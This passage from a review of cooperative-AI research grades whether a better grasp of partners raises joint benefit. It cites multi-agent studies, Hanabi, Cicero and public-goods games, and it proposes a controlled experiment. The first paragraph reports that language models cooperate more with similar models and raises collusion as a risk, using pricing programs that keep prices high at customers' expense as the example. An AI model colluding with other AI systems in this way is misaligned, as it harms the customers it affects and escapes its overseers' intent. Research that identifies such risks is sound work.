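Cooperation may also stay within groups of similar models. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that, across 276 pairings of 23 models, cooperation increases when the paired models are similar. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) argues that signals of similarity can induce models to cooperate. Such cooperation would be welcome between two delivery robots, but not between two pricing programs that keep prices high at their customers' expense. Dafoe and colleagues recognize exclusion and collusion as risks, and they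 present their hypothesis as a starting point for research, not an established result.

### The grade for joint benefit

Joint benefit remains "partly met" for all four sub-problems. The Bayesian Reciprocator strengthens the case for recursive beliefs because it produced joint gains in mixed-motive games among exploitative partners. Previously, the rating for recursive beliefs depended on Hanabi, where teammates share every point. Simulations from a single group are not enough to raise the rating to "met", especially since the designers built in the agent's concern for others.

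The public-goods results are not a reason to lower any marks, because they compare models that differ in many ways, and the most uncooperative models may have understood their partners well enough. Cicero is not a reason to raise any marks, because its success was individual rather than shared.

For language models in mixed-motive games, the claim that better understanding increases joint benefit is best marked "not tested". A suitable experiment would keep the model and its instructions the same, vary only how much it can learn about its partners' beliefs and preferences, and include some partners who try to exploit it. It would measure the players' combined earnings after subtracting any losses from punishment.
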